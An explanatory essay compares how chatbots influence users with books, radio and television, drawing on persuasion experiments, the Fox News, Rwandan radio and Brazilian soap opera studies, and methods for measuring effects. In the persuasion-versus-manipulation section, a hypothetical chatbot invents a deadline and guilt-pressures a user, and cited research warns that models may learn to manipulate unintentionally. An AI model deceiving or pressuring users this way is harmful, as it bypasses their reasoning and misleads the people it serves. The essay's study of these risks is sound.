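# How AI influence on its users compares with books and broadcast media as models grow more capable

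## What would it mean for the character of influence to change?

Media influence is any change in a person's beliefs, attitudes, choices or habits that a medium causes, whether or not anyone intended it. Social scientists have studied it in print, radio and television for about a century. The newest case is chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text in reply to text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots each week, some of them about politics. A book or broadcast gives everyone the same content, while a chatbot can reply to each person, and the models behind it keep improving. Whether this creates a new kind of influence or only more of the old kind depends on what counts as a new kind.

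Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering its centre, and a resident, Ruth, wants to decide what she thinks of the plan. Her main worry is that she drives her father to hospital twice a week. She might read a long, careful book chapter on road pricing, but its author had never heard of her city, and the chapter doesn't address her worry. She might instead watch a television programme, with a subject and guests chosen by a producer. Her neighbours watched it too, and when one guest misstated the size of the charge, the council complained the next morning. Or she might ask a chatbot about the hospital trips. She immediately gets an answer about an exemption, and when she objects that the forms are a nuisance, the next answer deals with the forms. By the end she supports the charge. If the exemption does not exist, only Ruth has seen the mistake, and she has not noticed it.

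### How the media differ

| | Book | Radio or television | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source reply? | No | Rarely, as in a phone-in | Yes, to every message |
| Who picks the topic? | The author, though the reader picks the book | Producers and editors | Usually the user, though replies can steer |
| How much arrives per minute? | As much as the reader can read | As much as a presenter can speak | As much as the reader can read |
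| Does it adapt and remember? | No | No | It adapts within a conversation; some products also store earlier ones |
| Do others see the same content? | Yes | Yes, often at the same moment | Rarely |
| Who answers for it? | A named author and a publisher | A broadcaster | A company whose staff have not read the reply |

The complaint that writing cannot answer its readers is very old. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation), Socrates compares written words to painted figures. The words seem alive, but if you question them they "always say only one and the same thing". Socrates adds that a text cannot select its readers, so it reaches both people who understand it and people who have no interest in it. When somebody attacks it unfairly, its "father", the author, has to defend it.

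In the Phaedrus, Plato contrasts writing with a living word that can defend itself and is fitted to its listener. A chatbot fits much of that description. But Socrates and Phaedrus agree that the living word belongs to someone who knows the subject, and it is doubtful that a chatbot does, since it can fluently defend a false claim. A chatbot's answer also lacks what Plato calls a father, because no author chose its words.

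Modern media theory also has trouble placing chatbots. Thompson (2020), in *Mediated Interaction in the Digital Age*, distinguishes face-to-face interaction, mediated interaction (a letter or a phone call), mediated quasi-interaction (books and broadcasts, where nearly everything flows one way) and mediated online interaction. All four categories describe communication between people. A chatbot conversation goes back and forth like a phone call, but only one participant is a person. The back-and-forth seems to matter, since theorists have long held that conversation persuades better than a fixed message, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found the same for AI.

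When Hackenburg and colleagues set chatbots against elite debaters in typed conversation, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, or about 34 words a minute. The chatbots produced 294 words in under a second. This makes them far faster than a person typing, but a book also supplies words as fast as anyone can read them. Chatbots are unusual because they combine the volume of print with text that reacts to the reader.

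The effect of choosing a topic is easy to overlook because experiments tend to assign one. Participants in the debating study were each given one of ten British policy questions, whereas Ruth chose her own. Somebody who asks a question wants an answer, which could make her easier to influence on that point or harder to lead anywhere else. Researchers can't tell which from an experiment with assigned topics.

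A chatbot can adapt to what the user has just typed and to stored facts about her, such as her age or politics. The second is usually called personalisation, and *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether it makes AI more persuasive.

Broadcasting became accountable partly by accident. *The Broadcast Public and Its Problems* (2011) describes how radio could have become a platform for public participation but instead became a centralised one-way medium, with a professional journalistic ethics and a fairly passive audience. The paper considers this a loss for democracy, but it did leave listeners with an identifiable broadcaster to complain to.

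### More of the same, or something different

If only the amount of influence changes, the process stays the same but becomes stronger, cheaper or more frequent. Ruth weighs reasons as she would with a book, but she gets more of them and they bear on her own case. To test whether amount explains the whole difference, one could give some people a leaflet, others a human canvasser and others a chatbot, keeping the time spent and the number of factual claims equal. If the groups' views shift about equally, any lead that chatbots have in ordinary conditions comes from volume.

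A change of character could take several forms, and each would leave different traces.

AI could influence people through a different process than books and broadcast media do. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that it does, because a system that replies can adjust a manipulative strategy to the user in real time, and because long interaction allows persuasion in steps too small to notice. It would be evidence of a different process if AI's effect still differed when people spent the same amount of time with each medium and encountered the same claims. So would a shift in users' views over months that was much larger than the combined effects of the separate conversations.

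A change in the amount of influence is not always clearly distinct from a change in how it works. If claims arrive faster than a person can check them, more of the same may have become a different process. How long the effects last is relevant evidence, since psychologists expect opinions that people have hardly examined to fade sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues reasoned that long, rapid messages might leave people less chance to argue back, in which case the chatbots' effects should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. But five to ten months later, the chatbots retained 14% of their effect and the humans 5%. This suggests a difference in amount, but only weakly, because the remaining human effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

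The effect could also be of a different kind. In the *Phaedrus*, King Thamus tells the inventor of writing that it will make people forgetful, because they will stop practising their memory. His charge concerns what the habit of relying on texts does to readers, whatever the texts contain. Ruth's equivalent would be to stop comparing sources before she makes up her mind. To detect that, researchers could give randomly chosen people access to a chatbot for some months and then test their judgement without it. A decline that did not appear in people who had spent the same hours reading or watching television would be evidence of a new kind of effect.

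Finally, public correction of false claims could disappear even if each conversation stayed ordinary. The council could correct the television guest because it had heard the guest. It cannot do the same for chatbot conversations it never sees, and El-Sayed and colleagues point out that no human reviews the vast number of exchanges between users and these systems. Researchers could look for this change by measuring the time between a false claim reaching many people and somebody correcting it in public. If that interval were much longer for chatbots than for broadcasts, the character of influence would have changed even if a chatbot persuaded no better than a leaflet.

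### Persuasion, manipulation and influence nobody intended

Persuasion is an attempt to change a belief or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example through deception or pressure. Suppose an operator has set Ruth's chatbot to win support for the charge. Listing the true exemptions would be persuasion by reasons. Inventing a deadline to hurry her would be manipulation by deception, and suggesting that a daughter who cared about her father's lungs would not hesitate would be manipulation by pressure. Now suppose nobody set the chatbot a goal, and its answers open with air quality only because its training text did. Ruth may still end up more favourable to the charge, in which case the chatbot would have influenced her without any attempt to persuade her.

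El-Sayed and colleagues arrange the terms in much the same way, with rational persuasion and manipulation as the two branches of persuasion, and coercion and exploitation as separate forms of influence. They acknowledge that the two branches can occur together, as when a fitness coach cites sound evidence about health and shames the client about their body in the same session. Some writers use the word "persuasion" only for the rational branch. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses it to mean giving people reasons they can inspect and reject.

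It is hard to define what counts as getting round someone's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups the proposed definitions into families and finds problems with each. If manipulation is hidden influence, nagging and guilt trips don't count, because the target usually notices them. If it is trickery, the definition covers Iago's treatment of Othello but still excludes nagging. If it is pressure short of coercion, the definition includes nagging but excludes pure misdirection. Several philosophers therefore accept either trickery or pressure as sufficient. The resulting concept covers two rather dissimilar mechanisms, so testing only for lies will miss manipulation by pressure.

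A further problem, especially difficult for software, is whether manipulation requires intent. The encyclopedia gives the example of an algorithm that tries out versions of an interface and keeps whichever gets more people to buy, vote or stay. It could easily settle on a design we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. One could say that manipulation never required intent, that this isn't manipulation because there is no intent, or that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. Another view is that the fault lies in carelessness about how the influence works. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) analyses manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It concludes that without an agreed definition and reliable measurements, we cannot rule out that systems learn to manipulate even when their designers don't intend it.

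The law and the research also differ on what counts as harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as a harm in itself, even when it fails. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Tests for manipulation therefore measure how often a model attempts it (its propensity) separately from how far people move (its efficacy).

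None of this shows whether the character of influence has changed. Advertisers used guilt and misdirection long before chatbots existed, and a completely honest chatbot could still change people's habits or make claims that no one rebuts publicly.

### How a trial measures an effect

Ruth's city runs a randomised trial to measure the chatbot's effect. It recruits 1,000 residents and draws lots to split them in half. One half is invited to talk with a chatbot that argues for the charge. The other half, the control group, is invited to chat with it about gardening. Because the split is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, so the city can attribute a later difference between them to the argument.

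Afterwards everyone rates their support from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50 and the other group 56, a difference of 6 percentage points (pp). Researchers also use pp for differences in the share of people who hold a view. In the same trial, 48% of the control group and 52% of the other group might favour the charge, a 4 pp effect, so the two uses are not interchangeable.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual answers vary. With an SD of 25 points, the city's effect is 6 ÷ 25, or 0.24 SD. Chance also affects the result of any one trial. The usual 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true effect in 95 of 100 such trials, would run from about 3 to 9 pp here.

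Suppose that 200 of the 500 people invited to the persuasive chat never opened it. The 6 pp figure includes them because it is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment whether or not the person received it. Dropping the 200 would make the comparison unreliable, since people who skip the chat may be busier or more hostile to the charge. If the invitation alone changes nobody's mind, the 300 who chatted (60%) account for the whole difference, and the effect on them is 6 ÷ 0.6, or 10 pp.

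The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. Hackenburg and colleagues gave theirs a chat on a neutral topic, so their figures measure the full effect of the persuasive conversation. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards that favoured one option on the same topic as the conversation. Their figures measure what talking to the model added to reading the cards, so the same conversation would normally show a smaller effect in their design.

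### From one conversation to a population

A large effect in a trial can still be a small effect in a city. The link between them is a multiplication:

**average effect in a population = reach × effect on those reached × share that lasts**

Reach is the proportion of people who encounter the influence. If 5% of the city's residents have such a conversation, it moves them by 10 percentage points, and a fifth of that shift remains after six months, then the average resident has moved by 0.05 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.1 percentage points.

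*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) draws on the political scientist John Zaller's point that voters must receive a message before they can accept it. The psychologist William McGuire divided this process into more stages. Part of the audience drops out at each one, so only high exposure produces a measurable effect in a population, as *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, a paper on an American health campaign, explains. This is hard to see in experiments, because researchers put the message in front of people. *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness*, a study of brochures in doctors' waiting rooms, calls this "forced exposure" and notes that researchers easily forget about it.

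The number of people a message reaches can matter more than its effect on each of them. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports a calculation by Allen, Rand and Watts, who tested 130 vaccine headlines in experiments and used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 Facebook links. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view, but they drew only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. Unflagged content that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much in total. These are modelled effects on intentions, not counts of actual vaccinations, but the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error. The calculation was possible because many people saw the same headlines and Facebook could count the views. Researchers have no comparable list of shared items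 for private conversations with AI.

The share of a persuasive effect that lasts means little unless we know how long after the conversation it was measured. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points roughly five weeks later, so nearly two-fifths of the effect remained. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 points after five to ten months, leaving about a seventh. The studies differ in topic, model and country, so it would be a mistake to combine the two figures into a single estimate of how the effect fades over time.

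The formula has three limitations. First, it needs the effect on the people the chatbot actually reaches, and people who seek out a chatbot may differ from people who take paid surveys. Second, it describes a single attempt to persuade, so it leaves out the effects of months of use when nobody is trying to persuade. To measure those, researchers have to randomise access to the chatbot itself. Third, it uses an average, which can hide opposite effects. Ruth may come away from the chatbot 10 points more in favour of the charge, while her neighbour, who resents the charge, asks the same chatbot his own questions and comes away 10 points more opposed. Their average would stay the same, and only a measure of the gap between their views would detect the change.

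## How strongly do books, radio and television change people?

A single story or advertisement usually changes people a little, and the change often fades. Years of access to a television channel can shift election results or the number of children people have. How strong a chatbot's influence looks will therefore depend on which of these results it is set against. The relevant details are what people were exposed to, for how long, and what the researchers compared it with.

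### What a story does to its readers

People spend far more time on novels, films and songs than on sermons and editorials, but for decades psychologists who studied persuasion focused mostly on arguments. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) proposed that readers can become so absorbed in a story that they can't call to mind facts from outside it. They called this state transportation and measured it with 15 questions, such as whether the reader's mind had wandered and how vividly the reader could picture the characters.

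In their first experiment, 97 students read a nine-page story adapted from a bestselling book about how people die. In it, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The story implies that malls are unsafe and that such patients need supervision, without arguing for either. Readers who reported more absorption were more inclined to believe both, although the result about patients was borderline. In the third experiment, with 274 readers, the more absorbed readers rated stabbings as more frequent by 0.31 SD. The gap on patients' freedom was only 0.16 SD, which could be due to chance. Whether the story was laid out as a newspaper report or as magazine fiction made almost no difference to what students believed afterwards.

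These figures compare absorbed readers with less absorbed ones, and people who already feared violence might have found the story more gripping. To check this, Green and Brock asked 50 students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before they read the story, and found that those beliefs did not predict absorption. In a fourth experiment, they gave some of 258 readers instructions that reduced absorption, and beliefs in line with the story weakened too. This is good evidence that absorption matters, but measuring how far the story moved an average reader would require a comparison with people who read something else.

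The proposed mechanism is that absorbed readers are less inclined to stop and object, feel the events a little as if they were their own experience, and grow attached to the characters. A gripping story about a hospital trip might have kept Ruth from objecting to the forms at all. This process is quite different from weighing an argument, so print already influences people in at least two ways. A chatbot that relied on argument more than novels do would not be a new kind of influence for that reason alone.

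### Counting the people a medium convinces

Research on newspapers and television often counts votes. A raw difference in votes can mislead, because a message may reach few people and some of those already agree with it. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, correct for both with the persuasion rate, a measure that DellaVigna and the economist Matthew Gentzkow later applied across the field. It is the share of people who were not already convinced, and whom the message reached, that the message won over:

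**persuasion rate = difference between the groups ÷ (difference in exposure × share not already convinced)**

A newspaper experiment shows how a persuasion rate is calculated. Gerber, Karlan and Bergan gave randomly chosen people in the Washington area a free subscription to the *Washington Post* before a 2005 election for governor. Afterwards, 36.3% of recipients said they had voted Democratic, against 29.1% of the control group, a difference of 7.2 percentage points. DellaVigna and Kaplan put exposure at 94%. In the control group, 70.9% had not voted Democratic, including those who had not voted. The persuasion rate is therefore 7.2 ÷ (0.94 × 70.9), or about 11%.

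That calculation assumes that everyone who received the paper read it. If only half of them did, the rate would double to about 22%, even though the votes were the same. Other people in the experiment received the conservative *Washington Times*, and their Democratic vote also rose, although chance could explain the increase. It is therefore hard to be sure that the 11% reflects the *Post*'s political slant.

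DellaVigna and Kaplan's own study concerns Fox News, a conservative cable channel that started in October 1996. Local cable companies had limited channel space and signed contracts at different times, so one town might have Fox by 2000 while its neighbour did not. The channel was available in 32.5% of the towns served by AT&T, which had bought a company that signed early, compared with 7.5% of those served by Adelphia, which reached an agreement late. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared how the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns, after adjusting for differences in population and cable service.

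The Republican share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox. DellaVigna and Kaplan think this difference, roughly 200,000 votes nationwide, was probably enough to decide the very close election of 2000. The towns that later received Fox had not been moving towards the Republicans between 1988 and 1996, which is evidence against the possibility that Fox went to places that were already turning conservative. The Republican vote for the Senate also rose, by about 0.7 points, even though Fox gave most of those races no direct coverage. An effect this small is easy to miss, and DellaVigna and Kaplan had found none in an earlier draft of the paper.

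The effect was small across a town but may have been large among viewers, depending on who counts as a viewer. If it is anyone who remembers watching Fox in the past week, the channel convinced between 3% and 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. If it is only people whose diaries record at least one full half-hour, the range rises to 11% to 28%, because the same number of votes is divided by a smaller estimated audience.

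Part of the gain came from people who would otherwise not have voted. The effect was no smaller in 2004 than in 2000. DellaVigna and Kaplan take this as evidence against the idea that viewers were fooled only until they noticed the channel's slant, because viewers who fully allowed for the slant should have returned to their earlier voting habits.

### How a broadcast reaches people who did not hear it

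The most serious evidence on radio comes from the 1994 Rwandan genocide, in which at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority died. The station RTLM, founded by extremists from the Hutu majority, called for the extermination of the Tutsi and told listeners that the government would not punish the killers.

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates the effect of RTLM, a radio station that incited genocide in Rwanda. Because hills block radio signals, some villages had good reception and others did not. The study compares how many people the authorities later prosecuted for violence in each village. An increase of one standard deviation in a village's RTLM coverage was associated with 12% to 13% more participation. Coverage by another station, which did not incite genocide, had no such effect. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide to RTLM, roughly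 a tenth of the total.

The broadcasts added an estimated 6,000 militia members in villages that could receive the signal and another 16,000 through spillovers into neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators fit this pattern, suggesting that the station persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

The exact figures should be treated with caution, because good reception does not prove that people listened and prosecutions are an imperfect count of participation. RTLM also did more than persuade people in the ordinary sense. News that the state would reward killing and leave it unpunished changes what people expect to happen to them, whatever they think of their neighbours. Still, the spillovers show that simply multiplying reach, effect and persistence leaves out the people whom the audience goes on to influence. A trial that questions only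 the person who heard a broadcast or talked with a chatbot would also miss them.

### Why a message that works in the laboratory can fail in a campaign

In experiments by Ansolabehere and Iyengar in southern California in the early 1990s, 1,716 people watched political advertisements and then said how they would vote. One 30-second advertisement raised the sponsoring party's share from 53.0% to 56.8%. DellaVigna and Kaplan convert this into a persuasion rate of 8%, which is about the same as the lower estimates for months of Fox News.

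Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck later ran 59 randomised experiments on political advertisements and found small effects. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) say the effect of such advertisements on a candidate's ratings is comparable to a shift of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They measured the same shift after a chatbot had covertly argued a case for two months.

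The effects can vanish outside the laboratory. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on how campaigns affect people's choice of candidate and found an average effect of zero in general elections. They then ran nine new experiments on personal contact, which increased the evidence on that method tenfold, and the average was again zero. According to HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes*, zero is also their best guess for television and online advertisements, though there is less evidence on those.

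Some people can change their minds even when the average effect is zero. The campaign group Working America ran experiments early in a race to find voters who responded to a visit, then sent its canvassers to similar people. Scholars Strategy Network (2017) reports that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing targets by polling and intuition. Those voters stayed persuadable until election day.

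Getting people to vote is also much easier than changing whom they vote for. When canvassers knocked on doors in New Haven in 1998, turnout rose from 42.2% to 46.3%, although they reached only 27% of the people on their list. The persuasion rate was 26%, three times that of the laboratory advertisement. Someone who means to vote but hasn't got round to it needs only a prompt, while a committed Republican has reasons to resist a Democratic canvasser.

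In 1959 the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to explain why experiments routinely found large changes in attitude while surveys of real audiences found few. Part of his explanation was that experiments expose everyone to the message, whereas outside the laboratory many people never receive it, and those who do often agree with it already. Experimenters also tend to ask for opinions straight afterwards, before the effect can fade, and they often pick topics on which people hold no firm view. In a presidential election, by contrast, voters know the parties, have often made up their minds, and quickly hear the other side's reply.

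Competition seems to reduce a channel's influence even when its audience is devoted. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News had a smaller effect in towns where cable offered more channels.

Field effects are not always smaller than laboratory effects. Fox News and RTLM both influenced people in the field. A laboratory experiment can overstate the effect of a single advertisement because it gives the message an unusually good chance to persuade. It can also miss most of a channel's effect because it cannot reproduce years of daily viewing or a militia leader passing the message on.

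### Audiences that can leave

When American households had only a few channels, the evening news reached many people who had no special interest in it, because nothing else was on. The political scientist Markus Prior argued that cable television changed this. People who preferred entertainment could now watch it all evening, and many stopped watching the news, while people who liked news watched more of it.

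Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson tested that choice in the laboratory. In the usual experiment, participants must watch a partisan programme. When Arceneaux and Johnson let some participants switch to entertainment, the programme's effect shrank, partly because fewer people watched it. It also shrank because people who would rather watch something else are often easier to persuade, since they have heard less of the argument before. An experiment that makes everyone watch therefore measures its largest effects on people who would not normally watch the programme.

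Using viewing records, Broockman and Kalla found that one in five registered Republicans watches at least eight hours of Fox News a month, and that about 15% of Democrats watch a similar amount of CNN and MSNBC, two channels with more liberal audiences (Lempinen, 2023). Weak partisans, independents and supporters of the other party make up over half of the audience for partisan channels, according to PoliSciData's summary of the same research. So partisan channels reach people they could persuade, but few of their loyal viewers also watch the other side's channels.

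The problem of choice is greater with chatbots. A viewer who turns on the television for the weather may sit through a political report, but someone who asks a chatbot about the weather will normally get only the weather.

### What seems important and what seems normal

A broadcaster can influence which issues people consider important by choosing what to cover, even if it doesn't change their views on those issues. Researchers call this effect agenda setting. It is difficult to measure in ordinary life because viewers choose channels that share their concerns.

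Broockman and Kalla avoided this problem by paying people to change channel (Lempinen, 2022, *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*). They found 763 regular Fox viewers, who watched about 14 hours of its prime-time programming a week, and offered a randomly chosen 40% of them $15 an hour to watch CNN in the same evening slots. They used weekly quizzes to check that these viewers were watching CNN. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week for nearly four weeks in September 2020.

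Fox concentrated on racial protests and played down the pandemic, while CNN focused on the pandemic's severity and President Trump's handling of it. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that, as a result, the paid viewers were 7 points more likely than the others to support voting by mail. They were also 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, but they did not change party.

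Three days after the payments stopped, however, the viewers were far less likely than the comparison group to consider the issues Fox emphasised important. They trusted Trump less and rated Fox lower, but did not trust Biden more or rate CNN higher. Broockman and Kalla attribute this pattern to "partisan coverage filtering", which Picot describes in *Priority Theme Spotlight* as networks reporting information selectively, according to whether it benefits their side. A viewer who switches channels then learns facts the old channel left out, and can be influenced by them while remaining as conservative as before.

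Fox viewers who watched CNN for a month learned about the topics it covered and became more moderate on them, according to PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version published in 2025. Some theories of persuasion had predicted that their views would harden, on the assumption that people defend their politics against unwelcome information. Two months later, most of the viewers had gone back to Fox and, as far as the later surveys could tell, to their old opinions. Broockman and Kalla think that a favourite channel keeps renewing the views it encourages. If so, a channel's effect could be strong for as long as people keep watching, even if it fades after a short trial.

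Television can also change what seems normal. The communication scholar George Gerbner used the term "cultivation" for the way heavy viewers gradually come to see the world as television shows it. Other differences between heavy and light viewers weaken much of the evidence for such effects. In a 2003 survey, 33% of Fox viewers wrongly believed that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq, compared with 22% of the whole sample. Watching Fox may have led them to believe this, or people already inclined to believe it may have been more likely to watch Fox.

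Brazilian soap operas offer a better test. Brazil's birth rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, although the government never adopted a population-control policy and for a time banned advertisements for contraceptives. Over the same decades, the Globo network spread across the country, and most of the population watched its evening serials, called *novelas*. The families in them were much smaller than those of the audience. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) examined 115 *novelas* and found that 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and another 21% had just one.

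La Ferrara and colleagues compared areas before and after Globo's signal arrived. After it arrived, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about 0.6 percentage points, or 6% of the average. Two more years of schooling would lower it by about as much. The fall was 11% among women aged 35 to 44, while women under 25 showed no significant change, so women were apparently stopping having children earlier rather than starting later. The effect was largest in poorer and less educated households.

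Births did not start to fall before Globo's signal arrived, which counts against the main worry, that the network first reached places that were modernising anyway. Political favours also influenced who received broadcasting licences, so the network is less likely to have simply followed the falling birth rate. To test whether the serials themselves mattered, La Ferrara and colleagues looked at children's names. They found that parents within reach of the signal were more likely to name a child after a character from that year's *novelas*. The arrival of a rival network that showed imported programmes had no significant effect on births. These findings suggest that seeing recognisable Brazilian families with few children, rather than simply having television, helped lower births.

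A trial that asked viewers whether they favoured smaller families, an hour after one episode, could easily have found nothing.

### Which results belong beside a chatbot trial

The studies differ in how much people read, heard or watched and in how the researchers isolated the effect, so each corresponds to different research on chatbots.

| Older medium | What people received | Result | Comparable study of chatbots |
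|---|---|---|---|
| Political advertisement in a laboratory | One 30-second film | Persuasion rate of 8% | One assigned conversation, with questions straight afterwards |
| Short story | Nine pages | Beliefs 0.31 SD apart between more and less absorbed readers | None, unless the trial compares more and less absorbed users |
| *Washington Post* | A free subscription | Persuasion rate of about 11% | Free access for some weeks |
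| CNN in place of Fox | More than 20 hours over a month | Shifts of 6 to 7 points in some beliefs | Paid use of a different chatbot for a month |
| Campaign contact | Visits, calls or mail before a general election | Average of zero on choice of candidate | Political messages from a chatbot during a real campaign |
| Fox News on cable | Up to four years of availability | 0.4 to 0.7 points on a town's vote | Arrival of chatbots in some places before others |
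| Brazilian soap operas | Years of availability | 6% lower chance of giving birth each year | The same, followed for a decade or more |

Laboratory tests of advertisements are the fairest comparison for the usual chatbot trial, because in both, researchers choose who receives the message, make sure they receive it, and measure the effect immediately. Even so, a chatbot arguing about an obscure policy has an easier task than an advertisement for a candidate whose party everyone knows. The best way to address this is to test both media on the same topic in one experiment, as researchers have begun to do with chatbots and video advertisements.

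Effects measured in different units can appear to differ when they do not. In the trial in Ruth's city, 52% of the people invited to the persuasive chat favoured the charge, against 48% of the control group, and 60% of those invited took part. The persuasion rate is therefore 4 ÷ (0.6 × 52), or about 13%. Comparing that 13% with Fox's 0.4 to 0.7 points would make the chatbot look about twenty times stronger, but most of the gap comes from dividing only the chatbot's figure by its audience. Converting the same trial's 6-point shift on a 0-to-100 scale into a persuasion rate requires first deciding at what score a person counts as convinced.

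The CNN trial is a better guide to a month of chatbot use than any single advertisement, but its result combines the effects of watching more CNN and less Fox, since the paid viewers did both. A trial that gives people a chatbot will have the same difficulty, because the effect depends on whether an hour with it replaces a newspaper, a search engine or a talk with a friend.

Hardly any chatbot studies are comparable to the research on the slow effects of Fox News and Globo. DellaVigna and Kaplan could measure Fox's effect because the channel reached thousands of towns later than others. When a service arrives on everyone's phone in the same week, few places are left without it for researchers to use as a comparison.

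## Does talking with an AI persuade more than reading the same case?

In the largest experiments so far, people who talked with an AI shifted their views about three percentage points more than people who read a short text by the same AI. Where researchers checked again a month later, that difference had almost disappeared. The people who talked with the AI also spent far longer on the subject than those who read the text, so it is unclear how much of the three points came from the AI's ability to reply.

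### Nine minutes of talk against 200 words

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025) reports three online experiments with 42,357 British adults, some of whom are counted more than once in the total of 76,977 participants. They discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models, ranging from very small ones to GPT-4.5, one of the most advanced models at the time.

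Each participant drew an issue at random, such as whether Britain should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated on a 0-to-100 scale whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences, then explained their view in writing. Most were then randomly assigned to chat with a model instructed to persuade them without revealing that aim. Most of the control group chatted about something harmless, such as cats or working from home. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Everyone then answered the same three questions again.

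A smaller number of people received a fixed text. GPT-4o wrote for 1,503 of them in the first experiment and GPT-4.5 for 926 in the third, and the model had to make its whole case in about 200 words. Compared with the control group, GPT-4o's readers moved by 6.1 pp and GPT-4.5's readers by 6.9 pp. Talking beat reading by 2.94 pp with GPT-4o and by 3.60 pp with GPT-4.5. The confidence intervals run from 1.45 to 4.43 and from 2.55 to 4.65, so chance is a poor explanation for either lead. The paper describes the leads as 41% and 52% of the text's effect. (Dividing 2.94 by 6.1 gives 48%, so the 41% presumably rests on a slightly different sample.)

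The model wrote a new text for each reader, rather than giving everyone the same leaflet. For about half of the readers, it had already seen their starting score and their reasons. It had the same information in about half of the conversations, so advance knowledge of the person can't explain the gap. That knowledge also added less than a point in the conversations. Unlike people in the conversations, the readers couldn't reply and get a second message.

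The instructions also differed, because most conversations used a particular strategy, such as telling stories or leading with evidence, while the model that wrote the texts was told only to persuade. In conversation, the evidence strategy beat a plain instruction to persuade by 2.29 points, though some other strategies did worse than the plain instruction. A text written with the evidence instruction might have closed part of the gap with conversation, but the experiments did not include one.

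### The lead after a month

The first experiment had two rounds of conversations, and the researchers questioned participants again a month later. By then, 36% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained in one round and 42% in the other. The researchers take this as evidence that AI conversations can change attitudes durably.

Its supplement also gives follow-up figures for the readers, who took part in the round where 36% remained. Among people who answered both times, talking initially moved views by 8.80 points and reading by 6.05. After a month the shifts were 3.17 and 3.00 points, so the two groups were nearly level. The readers had kept about half of their initial shift and the talkers just over a third.

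This result deserves more attention because psychologists expect well-considered opinions to last longer, and someone who has argued with a chatbot for nine minutes has surely thought more about the issue than someone who has read two paragraphs. Perhaps some people who talked to the chatbot adjusted their answers towards its position out of politeness after a pleasant conversation, and that effect faded. Or people may remember only the gist of a case after a month, which 200 words are enough to convey. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

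This is only one result, though, from one model and ten issues, and there was no follow-up for GPT-4.5's texts. The lead is unlikely to have shrunk by chance (p = 0.019), but the readers' remaining shift could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5 points, so talking could have kept a lead of about a point.

### When every format carries the same arguments

Lisa Argyle and colleagues had reached a different answer earlier in 2025, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes their two experiments with nearly 3,700 American adults, one about immigration and the other about what schools should teach. The AI always argued against the participant's existing view. It did so in one of four ways:

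- a single paragraph making the strongest general case
- a paragraph adapted to the participant's demographic details
- a debate of six turns, with counterarguments and follow-up questions
- a "motivational interview", a method borrowed from therapy, in which the AI asked questions meant to help people talk themselves into a new view

Participants' views shifted by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average. Neither the debate nor the adapted paragraph persuaded people more than the general paragraph, and the motivational interview was often the least effective of the four. Argyle and colleagues analysed the messages by computer and found the same core arguments in every format. The British experiments lacked that control, which suggests the results differ because conversation persuades more than reading only when it presents more material.

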